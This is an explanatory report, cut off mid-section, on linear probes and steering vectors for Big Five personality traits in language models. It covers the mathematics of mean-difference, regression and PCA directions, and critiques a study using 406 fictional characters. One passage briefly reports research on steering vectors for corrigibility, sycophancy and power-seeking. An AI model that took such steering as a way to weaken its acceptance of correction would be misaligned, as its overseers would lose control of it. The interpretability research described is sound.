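# Linear probes and steering vectors for personality traits in large language models

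## Personality traits, activations and directions

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. While it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correlate with qualities of the text, such as how outgoing or anxious the writer sounds. A linear probe is a formula that estimates such a quality by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and summing the results. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the model's own during the run, to make the quality stronger or weaker. Since 2024, researchers have applied both tools to personality traits, most often the five traits of psychology's Big Five model.

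### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all of this work uses transformers, the architecture behind GPT, Llama and most other language models. A transformer first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a second part that transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

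*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now usual description of how a transformer's layers change a token's vector. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to it, so at any point the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. Activations have a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

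Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer therefore reaches all the later layers, much as an earlier layer's output would. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no preferred axes, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, and get the same model. So there is no general reason to expect any single number in an activation to mean something by itself. Researchers look for directions, which can combine all the numbers.

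### Projecting and adding

Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that extraversion corresponds to the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, and that the model produces the activation h = (1, 2, 3). To project h onto v, multiply the matching numbers and sum:

0.6 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0

Another activation, (2, 5, −1), gives a reading of 1.2 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the first activation lies further towards the extraverted end. The 5 makes no difference because v has a zero in that position. A trained probe usually also adds a constant to put its output on the scale of the trait scores.

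Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. With α = 2, the activation becomes (2.2, 2, 4.6) and its reading rises from 3 to 5. With α = −2 the reading falls to 1, and with α = −3 it falls to 0, which removes the component along v.

Adding αv to an activation always changes the reading along v, but the effect on the text depends on what the later layers do with the altered vector. A very large α tends to produce gibberish. Adding v also shifts the reading along every other direction that is not perpendicular to v, which helps explain why steering one trait can disturb others.

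A probe and a steering vector for the same model have the same number of entries, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* why they are different kinds of object. If the first coordinate of every activation is multiplied by ten, the difference between two activations also grows tenfold in that coordinate, but a probe's weight there must be divided by ten to give the same reading. A probe and a steering vector that matched before the change would no longer match. The claim that a good probe is also a good steering vector therefore needs an extra assumption about how to measure lengths and angles in activation space, which few people state in practice.

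### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes and steering vectors for personality traits presuppose that a trait corresponds to a direction in activation space. This is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as such directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is very hard to refute because other features could still be directions. The survey counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. A substantial fraction of the 612 simply assume the hypothesis to justify a probe or a steering vector.

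Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis can be tested only once someone specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data. Their best example is a small network that other researchers had trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes identified whether a square held a black or a white stone with 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. A probe for extraversion could likewise perform poorly because of a poor definition of the trait. Lee and colleagues also note that the main theoretical derivations of the hypothesis cover only the last layer, while steering tends to work best in the middle layers.

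The best-known feature that is not a single direction is the day of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B the activations for the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle, which takes two dimensions (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They also intervened on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use it for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day is two days after Monday.

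In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle at constant speed. The model's output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. They tested whether the in-between positions represented times of day or uncertainty between two days, and neither explanation fitted. They concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. The same concern applies to trait directions. A line can always be drawn between very introverted and very extraverted examples, but its midpoint may not represent moderate extraversion, so this has to be checked.

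### The Big Five

The Big Five personality traits grew out of the idea that a language accumulates words for the differences between people that matter to its speakers. Psychologists collected adjectives that describe personality, asked people to rate themselves or others on them, and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that account for the correlations among many ratings. People rated as talkative also tend to be rated as energetic, for example, and that cluster became extraversion. The other four traits are openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, which some questionnaires score in reverse as emotional stability. Analyses of answers to questionnaire statements produce much the same five traits.

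A common questionnaire has 50 statements, ten per trait, from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg created. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5. A higher rating for "I am the life of the party" raises the extraversion score. "I don't talk a lot" is reverse-scored, so the scorer subtracts the rating from 6, and a 5 becomes a 1. Each trait's score is the average of its ten ratings after any reversals.

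Reverse-scored items protect against respondents who agree with everything, but the protection varies by trait. Extraversion has five regular and five reverse-scored items, so answering 5 throughout gives the midpoint score of 3. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) reproduces a list in which eight of the ten emotional stability items are reverse-scored. Answering 5 throughout then gives 1.8, so a model that simply agrees with every statement would look neurotic.

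The Big Five personality traits correlate in people. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) refers to the "Big Two" model, which groups them into stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability) and plasticity (extraversion and openness). Traits within each group tend to rise together. So even if a language model copied human personality perfectly, there would be no reason to expect its five trait directions to be at right angles.

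### What "personality" means for a model

Some psychologists use "trait" to mean an internal cause of behaviour, while others use it to mean a summary of how someone tends to behave. This report uses the second sense, so a language model's traits are regularities in its output. Frising and Balcells use "personality" as shorthand for the systematic differences that users perceive between models and that correspond to dimensions of human personality.

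This usage does not assume that the model has experiences or a lasting character behind the text, or that five factors found in people are the right ones for models. Frising and Balcells suspect that a model may have no single consistent idea of personality and still improvise the details when told to be extroverted, which it could do in many different ways. Context also affects a model's apparent personality far more than a person's. A small change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, can make the same model sound assertive or cautious.

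### How researchers score a trait

The easiest method is to give the model the questionnaire. In *Shaping Personality of Large Language Models*, Huang, Saxena and Zhao showed a Mistral-7B model one statement at a time, asked how accurately it described the model on a scale from 1 to 5, and averaged the answers for each trait. Researchers can compare these averages with human scores. But each answer is a single-digit self-rating, which is weak evidence of how the model would write a letter or handle an angry customer.

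A situational test describes a scene and asks what the respondent would do. In an example from Blas and colleagues, the respondent is walking home and comes across children stoning a small dog that is tied up. Some situational tests offer fixed answers, while others ask for a written reply that someone then has to score.

Researchers usually use an LLM judge to score how strongly a text expresses a trait. The judge is a second language model that reads the text and returns a number according to written instructions. It can score any text, including ordinary conversation. It can also rate fluency, which is useful because strong steering may raise a trait score while making the text much less fluent. But the score depends on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Blas and colleagues avoided the cost of a large judge by training small classifiers on statements that express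 a trait or its opposite. Frising and Balcells still regard human scoring as the gold standard.

### From word arithmetic to personality

Arithmetic on meanings predates today's models. In 2013 researchers reported that, in the word vectors of that time, "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman". A method from 2020 used a separate classifier to alter a language model's activations, and one from 2022 found steering vectors by running a separate numerical optimisation for each vector.

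*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, August 2023) introduced activation addition, which computes a steering vector directly instead of searching for one. The method runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one activation from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it processes a third prompt. Steered this way, a model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, whose activations have 1,600 numbers each, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

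Zou, Phan and colleagues followed in October 2023 with *Representation Engineering*, a broader programme that included honesty, emotion and power-seeking. They treated reading a concept and controlling it as separate tasks that provide different kinds of evidence. Accurate reading shows only a correlation. Showing a cause requires manipulating the activation and seeing the behaviour change. Removing the component tests whether it is necessary, and putting it back tests whether it is sufficient. They also warned that what works for reading may fail for control, and work on personality has repeatedly run into this problem.

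A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (December 2023), which is often cited under the first author's earlier surname, Rimsky. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two opposite answers. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (here, accepting changes to oneself) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector did not raise the average probability of the sycophantic answer, which was 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with it. GPT-4 rated answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

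In February 2024, *ControlLM* (Weng, He and colleagues) applied the same kind of averaging to the Big Five traits, none of which was among those behaviours. It used contrasts such as answering yes or no to "You are always prepared?" Tuning the steering strengths brought the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat within 0.02 points of the human average on all five traits of a 120-item questionnaire; without steering, its agreeableness had been 0.41 points off. Because the vectors also came from questionnaire items, this result shows how the model rates itself but doesn't establish how it behaves elsewhere.

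In *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) induced individual personality traits. They also examined how a collection of personality vectors is arranged in activation space and how much information its main axes of variation carry. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) counts them among the first to steer personality.

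## How a trait direction is computed, and what each method recovers

Suppose a researcher has a few thousand activations and an extraversion score for each. The researcher could compute a trait direction by subtracting the average activation of the introverted texts from that of the extraverted ones, by fitting a linear model that predicts the scores, or by ignoring the scores and taking the axis along which the activations vary most. These methods can give very different vectors, even with unlimited data and a language model that encodes extraversion perfectly linearly. A made-up example with a known answer shows why.

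### A model with a known answer

Assume that every activation has the form

h = s·v + u

where s is the trait score, v is the change in the activation for each extra point of the trait, and u is everything else that varies between texts, such as topic, length and formality. Assume also that s and u average zero, and that u is uncorrelated with s.

The smallest useful example has two numbers per activation:

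h = s(1, 0) + n(1, 2)

Suppose extraversion s and formality n are independent, each with variance 1, and the activation is (s + n, 2n). The true trait direction is then v = (1, 0). The second number carries no information about extraversion by itself, but subtracting half of it from the first number removes formality and leaves s.

Most of the methods below use the covariance matrix Σ, which lists how much each number in the activation varies and how much each pair varies together. In the example, its rows are (2, 2) and (2, 4).

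### The mean difference

For a group of high-trait activations with average μ₊ and a low-trait group with average μ₋, the mean-difference direction is

d = μ₊ − μ₋

If u has the same average in both groups, it cancels, and d equals v times the difference in average score. In the example, suppose half the texts have s = 1 and half have s = −1. The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so d = (2, 0), which points along v.

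The important assumption is that the unrelated variation, u, has the same average in both groups of examples. It can be large and have any shape, although more variation requires more examples. Contrastive pairs help because the two members share a topic and most of their wording, so much of u cancels within each pair.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that for such pairs, adding the mean difference to every low-trait activation minimises the average squared distance to the high-trait partners, compared with adding any other fixed vector. This requires only finite averages, because it follows from the fact that an average minimises squared error. The result is about matching activations, and extending it to the model's behaviour would require a further assumption.

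Big Five scores are continuous, and splitting them into two groups throws information away. The covariance of each number in the activation with the score avoids the split:

Cov(h, s) = Var(s)·v

This also points along v, under the same assumption that u is uncorrelated with s. In the example it gives (1, 0) directly.

### Regression on scores

Least-squares regression chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise the average of (s − wᵀh − b)², where wᵀh is the projection of h onto w. The solution is

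w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, s) = Var(s)·Σ⁻¹v

The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ makes the difference. In the example its rows are (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so the regression direction is w = (1, −0.5). Its reading of an activation is

(s + n) − 0.5 × 2n = s

which is the trait score exactly. The mean-difference direction gives the reading s + n, which has a correlation of only 0.71 with s. Regression puts a negative weight on the second number because that number measures formality, which contaminates the first.

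On data like the training data, no linear reading has a smaller average squared error than the regression reading. On different data, it can do worse than the mean-difference reading. If formality acts along (1, −2) instead of (1, 2) in a new set of texts, the regression reading becomes s + 2n, with a correlation of 0.45, while the mean-difference reading is still s + n.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built this distinction into their mass-mean probes. They computed the mean difference in activations between true and false statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". To classify held-out statements from the same dataset, they multiplied the mean difference by the inverse covariance matrix. For other datasets, they used the mean difference alone.

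They also describe the correction as whitening, a change of coordinates that rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. The mean difference and the regression direction are parallel in whitened coordinates, so they differ in the original coordinates only because the activations there have unequal and correlated variation.

### Logistic probes

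When the labels are simply "trait present" and "trait absent", researchers usually train a logistic probe, which estimates the probability of the trait as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵀh + b))

and chooses w and b to give the correct labels as much probability as possible. There is no general formula for the result. There is one for a close relative, Fisher's linear discriminant:

w = Σ_W⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ_W is the within-group covariance, averaged over the two groups. Least-squares regression on the two labels gives this direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that the logistic probe also finds it given infinite data, if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. Under those conditions, the logistic probe, like regression, tilts away from v to cancel unrelated variation.

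Real activations may not be normally distributed, and they may vary differently across introverted texts than across extraverted ones. In either case, the logistic probe and the discriminant can differ, and neither is necessarily the best possible classifier.

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers ran into the same problem before modern language models, when they trained linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors and took large weights as a sign that the brain activity of interest was present at those sensors. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why this fails in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor picks up the signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1). Someone who judges the signal's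 strength at each sensor by the size of its weight will wrongly conclude that it is equally strong at both.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they extract a signal from the data. They call the vector that describes how the signal appears in the data a pattern. In the extraversion example, (1, −0.5) is the filter and (1, 0) is the pattern. One can compute the pattern for any single filter with

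pattern ∝ Σw

where ∝ means "proportional to". In the example, multiplying Σ by (1, −0.5) gives (1, 0), so the conversion recovers v. For ordinary least squares the two covariance matrices cancel and the pattern is always Cov(h, s), which means that the researcher could have skipped the regression.

The conversion finds the pattern of whatever the filter extracts, so it can't correct a probe that extracts something other than the trait. For example, the filter (1, 0) gives s + n, and the conversion returns (2, 2), the pattern of s + n in the activations.

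Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors and 1,000 measurements each, in which the signal made up 10% of the data. The patterns they computed from logistic classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. The raw weights, without a penalty on their size, had a correlation of 0.44 and varied much more between datasets.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found the same gap in language models. Their probes predicted whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. The probe weights did not point along the difference between the two groups' average activations, so Mehrafarin and Konstas built their interventions from the averages instead.

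### What happens when one adds the regression vector

As a steering vector, the regression direction does something slightly different from what its reading suggests. It splits into the two underlying directions as follows:

(1, −0.5) = 1.25 × (1, 0) − 0.25 × (1, 2)

Adding it therefore raises extraversion by 1.25 but also lowers formality by 0.25, even though it measures extraversion perfectly. The mean-difference direction (1, 0) measures the trait less well, but adding it changes only extraversion.

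The two vectors also have different units. v is measured in activation per trait point, while w is measured in trait points per unit of activation. If the model encoded extraversion twice as strongly, as (2, 0), w would halve from (1, −0.5) to (0.5, −0.25). A strongly encoded trait can thus have a short regression vector, and adding that vector unscaled would have little effect. Adding w divided by its squared length raises the probe's reading by one point. For the original w, this is (0.8, −0.4).

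This makes a steering strength (α) of 1 hard to compare between studies. Blas and colleagues use half the mean difference as their vector, so α = 1 moves an activation from the midpoint between the two groups' averages to the high-trait average. Marks and Tegmark scale each vector so that adding it changes the probe's output for an average false statement to its output for an average true one.

Another reason to use the mean difference d is its effect on the model's own measure of extraversion. Later layers may compute this measure using weights β that the researcher does not know. The research group EleutherAI proved that if β predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess, then βᵀd is positive. Adding d then always raises the model's measure, even if the labels match the model's concept imperfectly. No other direction has this guarantee. In the example, β = (1, 3) gives the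 measure s + 7n, which still has a small correlation with extraversion. Adding the mean difference (1, 0) raises that measure by 1, and adding the regression vector lowers it by 0.5.

The proof assumes a two-valued label, a later layer that reads the concept linearly, and a standard training loss such as the logistic one. It guarantees the sign of the change, but not its size or the absence of side effects. The guarantee is also for the worst case, so a different direction could work better in a particular model. If the later layers read extraversion with the regression weights, adding a vector in the direction of those weights would change that reading more than adding any other vector of the same length.

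The full mean difference is also the only vector that makes the two group averages equal when added to the low-trait group. Their average readings then match along every direction, including that of any probe. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows this with real activations. It trains logistic probes on 500 positive and 500 negative activations per dataset, then adds the mean difference to the negative ones. Along the probe's direction, the shifted activations line up with the positive ones, as their averages must.

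The two vectors also differ in how completely they remove the trait. Removing the component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 2n), which contains no extraversion. Removing the component along the regression direction leaves a multiple of s + 5n, from which a new probe could still partly recover extraversion. In general, for a two-valued label, removing the mean-difference direction prevents every linear probe from doing better than a constant guess.

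### The direction of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no trait scores. Its leading axis is the unit vector x that maximises

xᵀΣx

which is the variance of the readings along x. In the example this is about (0.53, 0.85), and it accounts for 87% of the total variance. Most of that is formality. The reading along this axis has a correlation of only 0.23 with extraversion, and adding the axis raises formality by 0.43 and extraversion by 0.10.

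The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For this axis and the regression direction it is about 0.09, so they are almost at right angles. Frising and Balcells observed similar angles in a real model. Such an angle isn't evidence that the trait has no direction, because it can appear even when the trait is perfectly linear, as in this example.

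PCA recovers v when the trait is the main thing that varies. If extraversion had five times the effect, with h = 5s(1, 0) + n(1, 2), the leading axis would be about (1.00, 0.09). Marks and Tegmark deliberately came close to this situation by writing statements that differed in little besides their truth, and the two leading axes of Llama 2's activations separated true statements from false ones. When they took activations at the last word instead of the full stop, however, the leading axes sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that all those ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

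Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the same leading axis as PCA if one first subtracts the average activation m from every activation. Without that step, SVD maximises

xᵀ(Σ + mmᵀ)x

and a long average activation dominates. If the activations in the example had the average (0, 10), the leading axis would be (0.02, 1.00), which is almost exactly the direction of the average. An extraversion dataset and a neuroticism dataset that use similar prompts have similar averages, so uncentred SVD could return nearly the same vector for both. That vector would describe what the prompts have in common.

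### PCA on paired differences

Representation engineering applies PCA to the differences between paired activations, h₊ − h₋. The subtraction requires labels for which member of each pair shows the trait, and it removes whatever the two members share. The result depends heavily on how one centres the differences.

Ordinary PCA on the pair differences subtracts their average, which is the mean difference that steering needs. Im and Li point out that if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, nothing remains after the subtraction and the leading axis is undefined, even though this is the ideal case for steering. In the example, this happens when both members of each pair are equally formal. If their formality is independent, the leading axis is exactly the formality direction (1, 2), and extraversion has no special role.

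The toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) offers ordinary PCA on differences and also a version that subtracts each pair's own midpoint. Each pair then contributes half its difference and the negative of that half. These vectors average zero without any further subtraction, so the mean difference survives, and PCA maximises

xᵀ(ddᵀ + C)x

where C is the covariance of the differences. If d is long compared with the spread of the differences, the leading axis is close to d. With equally formal pairs it is exactly (1, 0). With independent formality it is about (0.62, 0.79), which is still mostly wrong. So this version approaches the mean difference when the pairs are well matched, and it is hard to see what it adds to simply taking the average.

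The sign of a principal axis is arbitrary, since the data have the same variance along x and −x. *EasySteer* compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples onto the axis and flips it if the positive average is lower. Without such a step, adding a vector meant to make a model more extraverted could make it more introverted.

### When traits are correlated

So far the unrelated variation has been uncorrelated with the trait. Big Five scores correlate with one another, and prompts that elicit extraversion may also change the length or tone of a text. Let s and n now have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance of the activation with the extraversion score becomes

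(1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 2) = (1.5, 1)

The mean difference tilts in the same way, so adding it raises formality by 0.5 for every point of extraversion. The regression direction is still (1, −0.5), because the reading along it equals s whatever the correlation. Adding it lowers formality by only 0.2 per point of extraversion. Regression has the smaller side effect here, so the advice to steer with the mean difference depends on the groups being balanced in everything else.

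If someone has measured the other traits, there is a fix that keeps the advantages of a pattern. Collect the scores in a vector z and predict the activation from all of them at once:

V = Cov(h, z)·Cov(z, z)⁻¹

Each column of V is the change in the activation for one trait with the others held constant. In the example, with formality as the second score, the columns are (1, 0) and (1, 2) for any correlation below 1. A later EleutherAI post uses the same expression in a formula for erasing a concept from activations while changing them as little as possible. This method cannot correct for unmeasured variables, and it becomes unstable when two traits almost always rise together.

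### Shrinkage

Plain regression is unreliable with limited data, so researchers usually add a penalty λ|w|² for large weights. This is L2 shrinkage, or ridge regression, and it changes the solution to

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Cov(h, s)

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is much larger than the variance in every direction, Σ hardly matters and w is close to Cov(h, s)/λ. Strong shrinkage therefore turns the regression direction into the mean-difference direction, although the vector also becomes very short and needs rescaling before anyone steers with it. With s and n independent again, the direction is (1, −2/(4 + λ)):

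| λ | Direction | Correlation of its reading with s | Change in n per unit change in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.50) | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 0.98 | −0.17 |
| 6 | (1, −0.20) | 0.86 | −0.09 |
| 96 | (1, −0.02) | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |

Strong regularization also tends to keep a logistic probe's direction close to the mean difference. Im and Li note that when training starts from weights of zero, the first step goes roughly in the direction of the mean difference. A strong L2 penalty or early stopping helps keep the weights near zero. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, an L2 penalty raised the correlation between the raw weights and the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76.

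Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, followed this path from Fisher's discriminant to the mean difference for truthfulness and sentiment, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured λ relative to τ, the average variance per dimension within a group. With λ near τ, a random positive example outscored a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference, as the two-dimensional example would suggest.

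They also found that τ was about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in the Gemma model, so a penalty of λ = 1 would be strong shrinkage in Llama and practically none in Gemma. Two studies that both report an L2-regularised probe may therefore have used very different kinds of direction.

An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, pushes many of them to exactly zero. Haufe and colleagues show that a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal present at many sensors, so a sparse probe can look easier to interpret than it is. In language models, the penalty also depends on the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which generally have no special meaning.

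### Fewer examples than dimensions

An activation in a large model has thousands of numbers, and personality datasets often have fewer examples than that. Linear regression can then fit any scores exactly, so a perfect fit to the training data is not evidence that it has found the trait. For example, suppose two characters have activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) and extraversion scores of 1 and 5. The weights (1, 4) reproduce both scores exactly. If someone swaps the scores by mistake, the weights (5, −4) also fit exactly. The same is true of a thousand characters in a space of several thousand dimensions, as long as no activation is a linear combination of the others.

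Frising and Balcells, for example, averaged the activations of all characters with the same score before fitting, which they found made the regression more stable. A score that averages ten ratings from 1 to 5 can take only 41 values, so each regression had at most 41 points, while an activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers. With so few points, whether the directions mean anything depends on how well they work on other material, and Frising and Balcells tested them on personality adjectives.

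With so few examples, infinitely many solutions fit perfectly, and standard software usually returns the one with the smallest weights. If the parts of the activations unrelated to the trait are about equally long and nearly at right angles to one another, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions tend to be, this solution points in almost the same direction as Cov(h, s) computed from the same examples. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the solution partly cancels the directions with the most variation, as regression with more data would.

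Fisher's discriminant breaks down because Σ_W no longer has an inverse. Adding λI to Σ_W and letting λ shrink towards zero gives the part of the mean difference that is orthogonal to all the variation within the training groups. Along this direction, all high-trait training examples get one score and all low-trait examples get another. The training data therefore look perfectly separated with no noise, but they would look the same with random labels. As its penalty vanishes, a logistic probe instead approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between the groups and depends only on the examples nearest to that gap.

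The usual remedy is to test the probe on examples it did not see in training, and to hold out whole characters or question types so that near-copies do not appear in both the training and test sets. Fitting the same probe to shuffled scores shows how well it can do by chance. Neither check catches a confound that runs through the whole dataset. For example, Blas and colleagues had models answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about themselves, and logistic probes on the models' activations were perfect on held-out statements in every case. Blas and colleagues attributed this to the words "Yes" and "No".

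## Regression against greatest variance: the study of 406 fictional characters

Frising and Balcells compared regression and SVD on the Big Five traits in a study posted in December 2025 and revised a month later. They used Llama 3.3 70B both to produce the personality data and to supply the activations. Their regression directions worked well as probes. When used as steering vectors, some of them changed which statements the model picked to describe itself, but they had little visible effect on longer answers. Including a character description in the prompt eliminated the effect.

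### From questionnaires to activations

Finding a trait direction by regression requires text from many personalities with known scores. Frising and Balcells had the model answer the 50-item questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, which avoided the expense of the ideal method, giving a questionnaire to hundreds of people and asking them to explain their answers. The characters include Hamlet, Homer Simpson and Elizabeth Bennet, as well as thirty from *Game of Thrones* and thirty from *The Wire*.

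The model received one statement at a time, chose one of five levels of agreement, and added a short explanation in the character's voice. As Tony Soprano, the mob boss of *The Sopranos*, it disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" and wrote about loyalty to family and friends. As Logan Roy, the media tycoon of *Succession*, it strongly agreed. The ten published answers on agreeableness give Soprano a score of 2.7 out of 5 and Roy 1.6.

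The explanations then served as persona prompts. In a new conversation, the system prompt told the model to be concise and to respond consistently with one of these descriptions. The user's message was one of ten instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training models to follow instructions. Frising and Balcells expected personality to matter for some of the ten, such as describing a difficult decision, but little for others, such as naming the three primary colours.

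For each run, the researchers recorded three activations at every layer: the mean over all prompt tokens, the activation at the last prompt token, and the mean over the response tokens. For each trait, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted the scores by least squares, separately for each layer and position.

The averaging is meant to remove everything about the characters except the trait. Soprano and Lady Mary Crawley, an aristocrat in *Downton Abbey*, score 3.7 and 3.8 for extraversion but have little else in common. An average over many such characters should keep mainly what they share. This works less well at the ends of the scale, where a score may belong to only one character. Each score also counts once in the fit, however many characters have it, so one extreme character can have as much influence as dozens of average ones.

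### The directions at layer 18

Frising and Balcells published the comparison for layer 18 of the model's 80 and found the same pattern in other layers. Regression directions for different traits overlapped little, while those for the same trait agreed fairly well across the three positions. The SVD directions were almost at right angles to the regression directions at the last prompt token. SVD directions from different positions were also almost at right angles to each other, but those for different traits tended to be similar.

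They took this to suggest that the direction of greatest variance contains no information about the traits, but the result doesn't support that conclusion. The activations for all five traits came from the same 406 characters, so SVD should return much the same direction each time, however the model represents personality. An axis nearly at right angles to the regression direction can also correlate with the trait, as in the two-number example with extraversion and formality. Correlating the readings along the SVD axis with the trait scores would settle the question.

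The low overlap between regression directions is only weak evidence that the model keeps the five traits separate. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, so directions that were mostly noise would look just as separate. The agreement across positions is better evidence of a stable signal, but all three positions come from the same runs, so a quirk of one extreme character could affect all of them.

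### Testing the probes on adjectives

A regression on at most 41 points can fit perfectly by chance, so the test on new material is important. Frising and Balcells prompted the model to answer consistently with adjectives known to go with a high or low level of each trait. They then projected the activation at the last prompt token onto the regression direction from that position. The projections cleanly separated high-trait from low-trait adjectives for all five traits, best in the middle to late layers.

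The adjective results are good evidence that the directions capture something general. The adjective prompts contain no characters or questionnaire explanations, so a probe that had only memorised the characters should fail on them. It is less clear that each probe measures its own trait. For most of the Big Five, the high-trait adjectives are more flattering than the low-trait ones ("kind" versus "rude", for example), so a direction for general approval could separate several of the lists. Testing each probe on the other traits' adjectives would show how specific the probes are.

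The training and test prompts also both describe a personality explicitly. The probes may detect that the prompt describes an outgoing person, but they may not detect a model becoming outgoing without such a description. The prompt mean reflects the wording especially closely. In a model like Llama, a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, and the description comes before the instruction, so the description's activations are identical for all ten instructions.

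### Labels from the same model

Llama 3.3 70B produced the scores, the descriptions and the activations. An accurate probe therefore shows that Llama's activations predict its own ratings. Frising and Balcells compared the characters' scores with those of 300,000 people who had taken the questionnaire online and found them within the human range. The scores are therefore realistic as a group, but the comparison can't show that an individual score, such as Tony Soprano's, is right. The characters come from an online quiz that has its own empirical baseline, so an independent check should be possible.

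The published answers are also biased. None of the 100 answers in Soprano's and Lady Mary's questionnaires is "strongly disagree" or "neither agree nor disagree". If the other characters' answers follow this pattern, extraversion scores can only range from 1.5 to 4.5. Emotional stability has eight reverse-scored items, so its scores would range from 1.2 to 4.2, and very calm characters would look less calm than they should. Each trait would also have at most 31 distinct scores instead of 41.

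Some answers contradict each other, probably because the model processed each statement separately. Answering as Soprano, it agreed that he leaves his belongings around, calling him a bit of a slob, but disagreed that he forgets to put things back, saying he keeps his space organised. Averaging ten items reduces such errors but does not eliminate them.

The questionnaire prompt was meant to produce explanations that did not identify the character. To check, Frising and Balcells gave two complete sets of explanations to ChatGPT-5, which named Tony Soprano and Lady Mary Crawley as its first guesses, each with 95% confidence. Both guesses were correct, though the confidence figures are not real probabilities, since those for the five Soprano guesses add up to 405%. The explanations contain obvious clues, such as Soprano's emotions shifting "like the weather in Jersey" and Lady Mary's mention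 of her household staff.

A description can thus carry information about the whole character, including accent, social class and whether the character is a villain. Villains tend to be disagreeable, so a direction for agreeableness may partly separate heroes from villains. The adjective test makes it unlikely that the directions capture only such associations. A more direct test would be to leave entire series out of the training data and then predict their characters' scores.

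### Steering a choice between statements

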